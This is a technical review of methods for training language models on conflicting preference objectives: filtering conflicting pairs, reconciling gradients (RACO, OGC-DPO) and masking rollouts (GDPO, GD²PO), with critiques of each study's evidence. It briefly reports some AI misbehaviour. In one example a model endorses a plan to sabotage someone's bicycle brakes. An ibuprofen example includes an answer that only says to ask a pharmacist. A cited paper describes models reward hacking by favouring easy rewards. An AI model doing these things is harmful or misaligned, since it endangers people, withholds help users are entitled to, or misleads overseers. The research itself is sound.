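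Much of the benefit probably comes from choosing pairs with large gaps, where one answer is clearly better. A filter based on a single reward model, which ignores the aspects, produced more than half of the improvement over a random 30%. Removing conflicts can't explain all of the benefit. In the 10% version, the method discards 70 of every 100 pairs, and at most ten of those conflict with the overall preference. Relabelling by average rating settles every such conflict in favour of the majority of the ratings, yet it gained only about one point over the original labels.

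The fourth row is the most direct test of discarding, because its method keeps every pair and uses the same term to reduce the influence of conflicting ones. At 10% conflict, this method was 1.4 points behind selection on AlpacaEval 2 and level with it on five other test sets. At 30% conflict, it was 3.7 points behind. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to errors in the estimated gaps, which enter the loss directly, and to low-value pairs, which still influence the policy at a reduced weight.

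They also trained on the 30% of pairs with the most positive PD. At 10% conflict, the model was about as good as the one with no preference training, and at 30% it was clearly worse. They conclude that such pairs are harmful and should be removed. The pairs do seem harmful on their own, which is unsurprising because the other aspects mostly favour the rejected answer, so a model trained only on these pairs learns to favour answers with a lower average reward.

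These results don't measure stability between runs. The spread the paper reports for some scores is across test sets, not seeds. The method was less sensitive to the amount of conflict in the data than ordinary training on all pairs with their original labels, losing 1.4 points compared with 4.7.

### Faulty labels and real trade-offs

Zhang and colleagues attribute conflicts mainly to poor data, while Xu and colleagues treat them as trade-offs between objectives that people value, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The two filters look similar, but discarding a conflicting pair removes likely bad data on the first account and an example of a real trade-off on the second.

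Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can safely take in a day. One answer gives the usual limit and the main warnings, and the other only says to ask a pharmacist. The helpfulness label favours the first and the harmlessness reward favours the second. The conflict may be an error, perhaps because the harmlessness reward penalises any mention of a dose. In that case, discarding the pair leaves the goal of training unchanged but loses a correct helpfulness label. If the risk is real, neither score is wrong, and discarding the pair removes an example of the decision the policy will have to make. Its behaviour on such questions will then depend on the original model and on how it generalises from easier pairs.

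The best alternative to discarding a pair also depends on why its aspects disagree. If a label is faulty, it can be corrected, and the majority of the other aspects may indicate how. This is one reason Zhang's method suits noisy data with four or five aspects better than data with two, where there is no majority. If the disagreement reflects a trade-off, there is no correct label to recover until someone decides which objective comes first.

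Real datasets contain both trade-offs and errors. In HelpSteer2, 60% of pairs fail the consistency test, and the first version of Xu's paper reports that 40% fail on harmlessness. If both figures come from the same scores, the other 20% fail only because the helpfulness reward doesn't favour the answer people preferred. That looks more like an inaccurate reward or a noisy label than a trade-off with harmlessness.

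In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) tested the effect of removing every conflicting pair. Each of their datasets has a preference and a separate criterion, and a pair conflicts if the preferred answer does worse on the criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and measured how likely it was to produce the preferred answer in a training pair rather than the rejected one.

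| Data | Preference | Criterion | Conflicting pairs | Before training | Conflicts removed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | Short answer | 57% | 0.454 | 0.489 | 0.566 |
| GSM8K | Detailed explanation | Correct answer | 71% | 0.351 | 0.358 | 0.453 |
| ARC | Reward-model score | Correct answer | 58% | 0.439 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| Math-Calc | More calculation | Correct answer | 56% | 0.420 | 0.516 | 0.652 |
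| TL;DR | Human preference | Short summary | 58% | 0.511 | 0.479 | 0.567 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Safety | 2.5% | 0.396 | 0.418 | 0.417 |

On the first four datasets, filtering kept only 7% to 41% of DPO's gain on the preference, and on TL;DR the model ended up below its starting point. With filtering, the criterion improved in every case. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the estimated chance of a wrong answer fell from 36% to 23% with filtering and rose to 42% without it.

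Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the dataset. On GSM8K, the lost preference learning matters little, because a more detailed explanation of a wrong answer has little value. On HelpSteer2, filtering made answers slightly shorter but gave up more than two thirds of the gain in helpfulness, which few developers would choose. Removing all conflicting pairs also lowered the average reward in all nine settings of *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), and Jang and colleagues got better images by keeping them.

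Liu and Yan also derive a way to check beforehand whether a dataset needs any intervention. In a small DPO step, conflicting pairs make the policy worse on the criterion and the remaining pairs make it better. If $p$ is the share of conflicting pairs, the balance is roughly

$$\rho = \frac{(1-p)\times \text{average criterion gap on agreeing pairs}}{p \times \text{average criterion gap on conflicting pairs}}.$$

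This estimate assumes that a given gap has the same effect in both groups. If the ratio is 1 or more, the agreeing pairs can offset the conflicting ones, so there is no need to filter. This was true of PKU-SafeRLHF, where filtering made almost no difference. For HelpSteer2 the ratio is 0.71, so the conflicting pairs should keep about 71% of their weight on average. In the experiments, answers stopped getting longer at a weight of about 0.76. The estimate was less accurate elsewhere (0.80 against an observed 0.50 on Math-Calc), but it correctly predicted whether ordinary DPO would make the criterion worse for all six datasets. None of the six required removing every conflicting pair to keep the criterion from getting worse.

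## Keeping conflicting pairs and reconciling their gradients

A developer can keep the conflicting pairs and, at each training step, compute a separate gradient for each objective and look for a direction that improves them all. Ordinary training instead adds the objectives' losses with fixed weights and follows the gradient of the sum. Using separate gradients discards no data, unlike filtering pairs or masking rollouts as *GD²PO* does.

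*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RACO, a method that keeps conflicting pairs and reconciles their gradients. Every training pair has a label for each objective, and each objective has its own DPO loss, so RACO needs no reward models. The user gives each objective a weight. The update adapts conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced for training one network on several tasks.

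### Two gradients in the plane

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Objective 1 has the gradient $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and objective 2 has $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. A training step subtracts a small multiple of a direction $d$ from the parameters, which lowers the loss on objective $i$ in proportion to the dot product $g_i \cdot d$. The plain average of the two gradients is $g_0 = (1, 0.5)$. Its dot products with $g_1$ and $g_2$ are 3 and −0.5, so a step along the average lowers the loss on objective 1 but raises it on objective 2.

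CAGrad searches near the average for a better direction:

$$\max_{d}\ \min_i\ g_i \cdot d \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

CAGrad's update can differ from the average gradient by at most $c$ times the average's length. Within that limit, CAGrad picks the direction that most improves whichever objective gains least. With $c = 0$, this is ordinary gradient descent. As $c$ grows, the direction approaches that of the older multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which maximizes the smallest gain regardless of the average.

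| Direction | $d$ | Progress on objective 1 | Progress on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.00, 0.50) | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| CAGrad with $c = 0.4$ | (0.68, 0.82) | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

CAGrad gives up about a third of the progress on objective 1 to turn a loss on objective 2 into a small gain. Its solution always has the form

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_p}{\|g_p\|}, \qquad g_p = \sum_i p_i\, g_i,$$

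where the $p_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. CAGrad recomputes them at every step. Here $p = (0, 1)$, so the whole correction points along $g_2$.

On a single conflicting pair, the two objectives' gradients always point in exactly opposite directions, because DPO can only raise or lower the probability of one answer relative to the other. No direction improves both objectives on that pair, so reconciling the gradients can only find a step that makes up for the harm to one objective by improving it on other pairs in the batch.

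### What the clipping changes

CAGrad protects the objective that gains least, even if the user gives it little weight. Chen and colleagues found that with unequal weights it could correct too far towards the less important objective. RACO therefore caps each $p_i$ at the user's weight $w_i$, setting $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$, and then rescales the correction to its full length.

The paper illustrates this with two prompts on which the objectives disagree completely. The user gives objective 1 a weight of 0.05 and objective 2 a weight of 0.95. CAGrad sets $p = (0.69, 0.31)$, so most of the correction favors objective 1, despite its small weight. Clipping changes $p$ to $(0.05, 0.31)$.

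| | Loss on objective 1 | Loss on objective 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain descent, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Plain descent, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

After one step, RACO has the lowest weighted loss, mainly because its step is longer. The clipped correction points almost the same way as the weighted gradient, so it mostly lengthens the step, and objective 1 ends up worse than under plain descent. After 100 steps, plain descent has the lowest weighted loss, and RACO falls between plain descent and CAGrad on both objectives.

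Under the paper's "Acceleration" theorem for two objectives, clipping never reduces the guaranteed drop in the weighted loss at each step compared with unclipped CAGrad, and usually increases it. However, by the same measure, the best possible correction points exactly along the weighted gradient, which amounts to plain descent with a longer step.

Clipping has no effect when the whole correction comes from one objective, as in the plane. If objective 2 had a weight of 0.05, clipping would reduce $p$ from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 0.05)$, but the rescaling would then restore the correction to its full length, so objective 2 would still determine the entire correction despite its 5% weight.

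### What the convergence theorem covers

A policy is Pareto-critical if no small step would improve every objective. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a small enough fixed step size $\eta$ and $c < 1$, any point on which RACO settles is Pareto-critical and is also a critical point of the weighted loss $L_w$, meaning that its gradient there is zero. After $T$ steps, the smallest squared gradient so far is at most

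$$\frac{2\,L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1 - c^2)\,T}.$$

This guarantee is limited support for RACO, because setting $c = 0$ gives the same guarantee for plain descent, with a tighter bound. At $c = 0.8$, which RACO used for some models, the bound is 2.8 times as large as at $c = 0$. The proof uses only the correction's maximum length, so the theorem would also hold for a random correction no longer than $c\,\|g_0\|$.

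RACO therefore heads toward a kind of solution that a weighted sum can also reach. If it produces better policies, the advantage must come from how training gets there, for example because it settles at a different critical point or makes more progress in the same number of steps. That is quite possible in a large network, but only experiments can show it. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas RACO estimates them from small batches, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

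### Summaries and safety

For summarisation, Chen and colleagues used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had picked the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one was labelled more concise. The two objectives conflicted on 60% of pairs. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at five settings of the weights and compared RACO with plain weighted DPO and with AMoPO, another method without reward models. On 2,000 held-out pairs, they measured how strongly each policy favoured the better summary and how strongly it favoured the shorter one. With unequal weights, weighted DPO and AMoPO generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both.

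The measure limits where such a joint improvement can come from. It applies $\sigma$ to the difference between the two summaries' log-probabilities, so on a conflicting pair the scores for quality and conciseness always add up to exactly 1. If the held-out pairs conflict as often as the rest, the two averages satisfy

$$m_{\text{quality}} + m_{\text{conciseness}} = 0.6 + 0.8\,\bar s,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score on pairs whose better summary is also the shorter one. Both averages can rise together only if $\bar s$ rises. RACO's joint gain therefore shows up entirely on the pairs where the objectives agree, and a policy trained on those pairs alone might have achieved it too. The paper has no such comparison.

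In a second test, two judge models scored newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness. RACO again had the better trade-off, especially with unequal weights. These scores don't depend on the held-out pairs, but Lee and colleagues found that quality and faithfulness barely conflict in this kind of data.

To test RACO on safety, Chen and colleagues trained four models with 4 billion parameters on BeaverTails, which labels answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's answers with those of the two other methods. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53.0% to 76.5%. With weights of 0.2 and 0.5, it lost six of 16 comparisons, all on Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues explain that at these weights the other methods became slightly more harmless by giving up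 a lot of helpfulness.

The win rates are multiples of 1/166, so each probably rests on only 166 verdicts, with a margin of error of nearly eight points. About half of the results, including all six losses, could therefore be ties. The clear results all favour RACO. In one example, a user planned to break the brakes on someone's bicycle. The AMoPO model called it a great plan, while the RACO model told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the other person.

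Removing the clipping worsened results mainly at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and less at equal weights. The value of $c$ was 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues start from the claim that summing conflicting preferences makes training unstable, but they do not report how results vary across seeds, so it is unclear whether RACO makes training more repeatable.

### Do reconciled gradients beat fixed weights?

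The older literature on training one network for several tasks gives reasons to doubt that reconciling gradients helps. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen fixed weights matched the specialised methods across a range of language and vision tasks. It also warned that earlier comparisons had often tuned the fixed-weight baseline too little. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies with the same result and argues that the hard part is finding good weights efficiently.

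A recent test on language models also found small differences. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) combined DPO gradients for UltraFeedback's four aspects, giving more weight to aspects that seemed further from their optimum. On Gemma-2-2b, its win rate against the dataset's best answers was at most 0.4 points higher on any aspect than with equal fixed weights. It was the only method to improve significantly on the starting model overall (by 2.3 points in wins minus losses), but that result doesn't compare it directly with equal weights. Training barely changed the model under any method, so there was little room for the methods to differ.

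### OGC-DPO: buying one label at a time

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* assumes that labels are expensive and studies which ones to collect. Its method, OGC-DPO, treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate query. For example, it might request a label for which of two answers is safer without requesting one for which is more helpful.

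In each of six rounds, the policy writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. OGC-DPO buys 300 labels per round, or 1,800 in total. It picks the first 300 at random and uses them to train the policy and a small estimator for each objective. In later rounds, it scores every query as

$$\text{score} = |q - p_k| \times \text{novelty}.$$

Here $q$ is the policy's preference for the first answer relative to the starting model, expressed as a probability, and $p_k$ is the estimated probability that the first answer is better on objective $k$. The novelty term is low if earlier labels for the same objective would have changed the policy in a similar way. The policy then trains on the new labels using RACO's clipped update with equal weights.

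The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on three datasets. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine settings, usually by a small margin. The table compares it with collecting labels at random. The PKU-SafeRLHF gains are in raw reward units, and the others are on a scale where rewards normally run up to 100.

| Dataset | Objectives | Conflicting pairs among those selected | Gain over random: Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
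|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | 50–60% | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 29–44% | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 58–80% | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The paper attributes the high shares to its scoring rule but doesn't report how common conflicts were among all candidate pairs. Unrelated rewards would conflict about as often or more often, because a disagreement between any two objectives counts as a conflict.

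### Why a conflicting pair always has a signal

The argument for keeping these pairs follows from the DPO gradient. If $Y$ is 1 when the label favours the first answer and 0 otherwise, one pair's gradient is $(q - Y)\,h$, where $h$ is a vector that depends on the pair but not on the objective. Averaged over the two possible labels, the gradient for objective $k$ is $(q - p_k)\,h$. Suppose objective 1 tends to favour the first answer and objective 2 the second, so that $p_1 > p_2$. The distances from $q$ to $p_1$ and to $p_2$ add up to at least $p_1 - p_2$, and so

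$$\max\big(|q - p_1|,\ |q - p_2|\big) \ \ge\ \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}.$$

With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.3$, at least one label has an expected pull of 0.3 or more, whatever the policy's preference probability. On a pair where both labels have probability 0.9, both expected pulls fall to zero once the policy also reaches 0.9.

The derivation is correct, but a permanent signal isn't necessarily useful. At $q = 0.6$ the two objectives' gradients are $-0.3h$ and $+0.3h$, which cancel under equal weights. RACO can't help, because it searches for an update within a circle around the average gradient, and both the average and the circle's radius are zero. Training on a conflicting pair with both labels therefore teaches the policy to stay at a compromise. This doesn't improve both objectives, but it may be valuable, since a policy trained without conflicting pairs has to infer the compromise from other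 pairs.

OGC-DPO can avoid the cancellation by buying only one of the labels, so that the pair works like any other. Two competing methods in the experiment always bought labels for every objective on each chosen pair. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both did worse than buying single labels at random, with all three models. Cancellation may be the reason, but these methods also covered half as many distinct pairs for the same money, which could also explain the result.

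The argument also applies to conflicts that mean very little. In one of the paper's examples, both answers refuse, in nearly the same words, to give out a senator's home address. The helpfulness reward favours one refusal by 0.25 and the harmlessness reward favours the other by 2.69. With perfect estimators, these gaps would still guarantee a pull of about 0.25, half the maximum. A real trade-off, where one answer refuses and the other gives an address, guarantees a pull of 0.5.

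### The exclusion test

To test whether conflicting pairs help, the researchers reran OGC-DPO without them, spending the same budget on pairs where all the objectives agreed. The average reward fell in all nine settings. The drops were largest on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen and Llama, and smaller on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. If excluding conflicting pairs made no difference, the reward would fall in all nine settings by chance only once in 512 times, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing.

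The size and meaning of the effect are less certain. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* reports spreads over three evaluation seeds, not repeated training runs, so each version was apparently trained only once per setting. The paper gives only the average reward for this test, so one objective could have improved while another got worse. GPT-4o judged the main policies, but the paper gives no GPT-4o results for the version without conflicts.

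The labels on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer may also have been close to random. A reward model supplied the labels, which favoured the first answer with probability $\sigma(\text{reward gap})$, using the raw scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF the gaps are often several units, so the labels are fairly reliable. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer used ArmoRM, whose scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. In one HelpSteer example the largest gap on any aspect is 0.047, so the label would favour the better answer only 51% of the time. In an UltraFeedback example, one policy's response correctly states that neither a banana nor a cabbage is clothing, while another's states that a banana is. Their honesty scores differ by 0.91, but the label would still be wrong 29% of the time. If the experiment followed this description, the small differences in those six settings are unsurprising, and PKU-SafeRLHF provides most of the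 useful evidence.

### Why excluding conflicts hurt here

The OGC-DPO results most likely differ from those of Zhang and colleagues because the same reward models supplied the labels and the final scores. Zhang and colleagues filter out conflicts as likely labelling errors, and they used a different judge to evaluate their policies. In the OGC-DPO experiment, the harmlessness model also produces the final harmlessness scores, so a harmlessness label can be wrong only through the random draw. Excluding conflicts therefore removes few errors but a lot of information about the final scores. The filter might have done better with human labels or a different model as judge.

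The fixed budget rules out dataset size as an explanation for the loss, which Xu and colleagues could not do because their filter left a smaller dataset. But it also forces OGC-DPO to replace the queries it would normally choose with lower-scoring ones. By the paper's own argument, many of those labels would only confirm what the policy already prefers. The loss could therefore come from collecting less informative labels, whether or not conflict itself is useful. This matters a good deal with only 1,800 labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose from a much larger set of pairs that already had labels.

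The exclusion rule was also strict enough to remove a HelpSteer pair if verbosity alone opposed the other objectives. The policy therefore never trained on a pair in which the less verbose answer won. Selection by preference divergence could have kept such a pair.

RACO's update is designed for conflicting gradients, so it may have made the conflicting pairs less harmful than they would be under ordinary DPO. This explanation seems weaker, because differences between reconciled gradients and fixed weights have been small elsewhere, and the clipping matters least at equal weights, which OGC-DPO used. Jang and colleagues also got better results from keeping conflicts without any such update. The update did not keep training stable by itself either, since every method in the experiment used it and the reward of one competitor, ActiveDPO, still fell sharply in the later rounds on UltraFeedback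 with Gemma.

The studies also differ in which objectives' labels the policy learned from, and this may matter more than the update. In most of Liu and Yan's experiments, and when Xu and colleagues made a harmless model helpful, the policy learned from labels for only one objective. Conflicting pairs then trained the policy against the other objective, with no labels for that objective to offset them. OGC-DPO obtained labels for every objective, so harmlessness labels could offset the effect of helpfulness labels. Repeating the exclusion test with randomly chosen queries, with and without RACO's update, would separate the effect of the conflicts from the effects of the selection rule and the trainer.

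## GD²PO: masking answers on which the rewards conflict

RACO computes a separate gradient for every objective. GD²PO acts earlier, on the advantages that GRPO computes for each rollout, and drops the rollouts on which the rewards conflict. It builds on GDPO, a variant of GRPO that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) of NVIDIA introduced in *GDPO*. GDPO keeps every rollout and, like MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together.

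### What adding first loses

Suppose the policy writes two answers to each question, and an answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. On question 1, the better answer earns one point and the other none. On question 2, the better answer earns both points and the other none. GRPO adds the points first and then divides by the spread within the group, so the better answer gets +1 and the other −1 on both questions. GDPO gives ±1 on question 1, where only one reward differs, and ±2 on question 2, where both do. The second question then has twice the influence on the update, which seems right because its better answer is better in two ways. (Liu and colleagues report ±0.71 and ±1.41 for this example because they use the sample standard deviation.)

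GDPO then standardises the sums again, this time across the whole batch of prompts. This preserves the two-to-one ratio and stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO can learn from groups in which every rollout has the same total reward. In their example, three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. Each total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero, and they write that GDPO's are not. With equal weights, however, GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the standardised scores, (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), cancel exactly. GDPO preserves many distinctions that GRPO loses, but it still produces no update when each rollout earns exactly one of two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards.

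Standardising each reward separately can also hide the size of a difference. Suppose two answers score 0.9 and 0.1 for correctness, and 0.98 and 1.00 for format. The plain totals, 1.88 and 1.10, clearly favour the first answer. GDPO turns the correctness scores into +1 and −1 and the format scores into −1 and +1, so they cancel. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which a reward that is already near its maximum keeps its influence on training. Its method reduces the weight on each reward as that reward's average approaches the maximum. This gave higher correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths benchmarks.

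The difference between GDPO and GRPO varies considerably between studies. Liu and colleagues trained models to call tools, that is, to choose an external function and fill in its arguments. Over five runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in maths. With equal weights on accuracy, format and length, GDPO averaged 52.5% accuracy and GRPO 37.5%. The model scored 55.9% before training, so both methods made it worse at maths while it learned the easier rewards. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on seven rewards and found almost no difference at three of four model sizes.

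### Granting an easy reward only with a hard one

Lowering the weight on an easy reward doesn't always stop it from dominating. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The share of answers over the limit hardly changed when they reduced the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. They then granted the length reward only to correct answers. In the table below, the first column shows average accuracy over their five maths benchmarks, of which AIME is the hardest.

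| Training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 68.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 68.3% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 70.3% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the condition raised average accuracy by 1.4 points but also allowed more overlong answers. With GRPO, it allowed even more overlong answers and left average accuracy unchanged.

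The condition resembles ALaRM's threshold, since the second reward counts only once the first is high enough. It also resolves one kind of conflict without discarding a rollout, because a short wrong answer no longer gains on length while losing on correctness. A correct answer that runs over the limit can still have a positive advantage on correctness and a negative one on length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, also recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline built that way, but one ran out of memory and another was unstable or crashed, so not all of these failures count against GDPO itself.

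### Two rules for masking

*GD²PO*, from a team at Alibaba, addresses a weakness in GDPO's final sum. A rollout with advantages of +1.0 and −0.8 and one with +0.1 and +0.1 both total 0.2, so GDPO treats them alike. GD²PO masks the first by setting its total to zero, so it has no direct effect on the update. In the same situation, S-GRec's gate drops only the secondary reward and keeps training on the main one.

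The hard rule masks every rollout that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. An advantage of zero conflicts with nothing. The soft rule instead measures how much of the signal survives the addition:

$$S = \frac{\big|\sum_i w_i A_i\big|}{\sum_i |w_i A_i|},$$

where $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage on reward $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight. It keeps the rollout if $S$ is above a threshold $\tau$. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.8, the rules treat two rollouts as follows:

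| Advantages | Size of sum | Sum of sizes | $S$ | Hard rule | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0, −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.11 | Masks | Masks |
| +1.0, −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.82 | Masks | Keeps |

If $s$ is the share of the total size that lies on the smaller side, then $S = 1 - 2s$. A threshold of 0.8 therefore allows $s$ to be up to 10%. With two equally weighted rewards, the smaller of two opposing advantages must be less than a ninth of the larger, so the soft rule is barely more lenient than the hard one. At a threshold of 0.5, the smaller advantage can be up to a third of the larger.

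The hard rule keeps far fewer rollouts as the number of rewards grows, for the same reason that reward-consistent pairs became scarce. With five unrelated rewards that never tie, it keeps only about one in 16.

GD²PO also multiplies each prompt's update by the fraction of its rollouts that survive masking, on the grounds that fewer rollouts give a less reliable estimate. If the surviving rollouts are independent and have the same mean and variance, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of their number. But masking already shrinks the update, because fewer rollouts contribute to it. With the extra factor, a prompt's influence is roughly proportional to the square of the surviving fraction, so a prompt that keeps two of its four rollouts counts about a quarter as much as one that keeps all four.

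The idea of filtering comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. The advantages on those prompts are all zero, so skipping them removes nothing from the update, whereas the hard rule can discard a rollout with a total advantage of 0.9.

### Tool calling

The first experiments trained three models on about 4,000 tool-use examples, with four rollouts per prompt. The correctness reward compares the model's tool call with the right one, and the format reward checks the structure of the output. The length reward favours longer reasoning, up to 512 words, which is the opposite of the length reward in the maths experiment. The test set is API-Bank, which has 597 questions in the version that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPDPO*. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the percentage of correct calls over five runs.

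| Rewards | Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, hard | GD²PO, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, length | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.46 ± 3.24 | 50.89 ± 6.37 | 52.96 ± 3.95 | 52.36 ± 3.16 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 61.24 ± 1.02 | 61.57 ± 1.96 | 62.88 ± 1.56 | 62.35 ± 1.99 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.05 ± 3.06 | 55.44 ± 2.01 | 58.79 ± 4.95 | 58.79 ± 5.05 |
| Correctness, format, length | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.77 ± 7.95 | 55.34 ± 2.63 | 54.47 ± 3.12 | 56.01 ± 2.24 |
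| | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.37 ± 3.11 | 60.50 ± 3.11 | 60.80 ± 2.56 | 60.97 ± 1.37 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.92 ± 1.99 | 60.70 ± 2.01 | 61.37 ± 1.42 | 62.75 ± 2.95 |

With two rewards, the hard rule beat the better of the two baselines by 1.50, 1.31 and 1.74 points, or eight to ten questions. Each gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the hard rule's own runs. With five runs per method, a gain would have to be about 2.3 times its standard error to be convincing, and the largest is 1.2 times. The hard rule did better in all three comparisons, which is weak evidence that masking helps.

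With three rewards, the soft rule had the highest correctness on every model, as one might expect when the hard rule discards more. It led GDPO by 0.67, 0.47 and 2.05 points, again within the spread. On the smallest model, the hard rule was slightly behind GDPO in correctness but produced the right format 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.9% for GDPO. The format figures varied by six to nine points between runs.

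An ablation on Qwen2.5-3B with two rewards adds the two parts of the method one at a time. Correctness rose from 61.57% with GDPO to 62.51% with the hard mask alone, and to 62.88% with reweighting as well. The gain from reweighting is about two questions, so it is unclear whether reweighting has any effect. There is also no run that masks the same number of rollouts at random, which would have shown whether it matters which rollouts are masked.

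Another experiment comes close to such a control. For each prompt, it ranked the rollouts by $S$ and trained on only half of them. Training on the half with the least conflict gave 61.84% and training on the half with the most gave 60.67%, compared with 61.57% for GDPO on all the rollouts. This order fits the theory, but training on only the most conflicted half lowered the result by just 0.9 points compared with GDPO, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these rollouts seriously disrupt learning.

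### Helpfulness and safety

The second task is a better test of masking, because the conflict between its rewards is more likely to be real. The policy trained on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with one reward model for usefulness and one for harmlessness. The same two models then scored the answers on three test sets, so the results show how well each method raised its own rewards. *GD²PO* gives no spread across runs here. These are the averages over both scores and all three test sets:

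| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, hard | GD²PO, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.756 | 5.760 | 5.808 | 5.779 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.425 | 5.600 | 5.703 | 5.667 |

The hard rule beat GDPO on both usefulness and harmlessness, on every test set and with both models, so it didn't raise one score by lowering the other.

The results for different thresholds are perhaps the best evidence that masking itself matters. As the threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the average score rose from 5.585 to 5.603, 5.616, 5.624 and 5.667. The hard rule, which is stricter than any of these thresholds, reached 5.703. At the lowest threshold, the policy did slightly worse than with GDPO, which masks nothing. (The caption for this comparison names a 3B model, but the scores at 0.8 are identical to those of the 7B model in the main results.)

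Masking helped less when the policy sampled more answers. With eight rollouts per prompt instead of four, the hard rule's lead over GDPO on Qwen2.5-7B shrank from 0.103 to 0.024. GDPO with eight rollouts scored 5.698, almost the same as the hard rule with four. Masking may therefore work partly as a lower-compute substitute for a larger group.

An independent test found no clear benefit from masking. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B three times with each method on the same kind of data, using reward models from the same developer. GDPO averaged 5.174 for usefulness and 6.435 for harmlessness, and the hard rule averaged 5.168 and 6.458. Their own method, which combines a separate gradient for each reward and masks nothing, reached 5.589 and 6.904. They attribute most of that improvement to how it balances gradients that already agree, so conflicts may not have been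 the main obstacle on this task.

### How conflict rates change during training

*GD²PO* also tracked the share of rollouts whose advantages differ in sign. In tool calling, these conflicts occurred mostly at the start of training for some models, but lasted longer or peaked later for others. Early in training, they were more common with three rewards than with two. On helpfulness and safety, they persisted throughout.

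Conflicts in tool calling may have declined because the length reward stopped distinguishing between answers. Its maximum is 1, and every method averaged between 0.99 and 1.00 at the end of training. When all four rollouts for a prompt earn the maximum, their length advantages are zero, which the hard rule treats as neutral, so the conflict disappears. This can happen even if the policy hasn't found a way to satisfy two opposing demands. Scores from learned reward models almost never tie, which would help explain why conflicts on helpfulness and safety continued.

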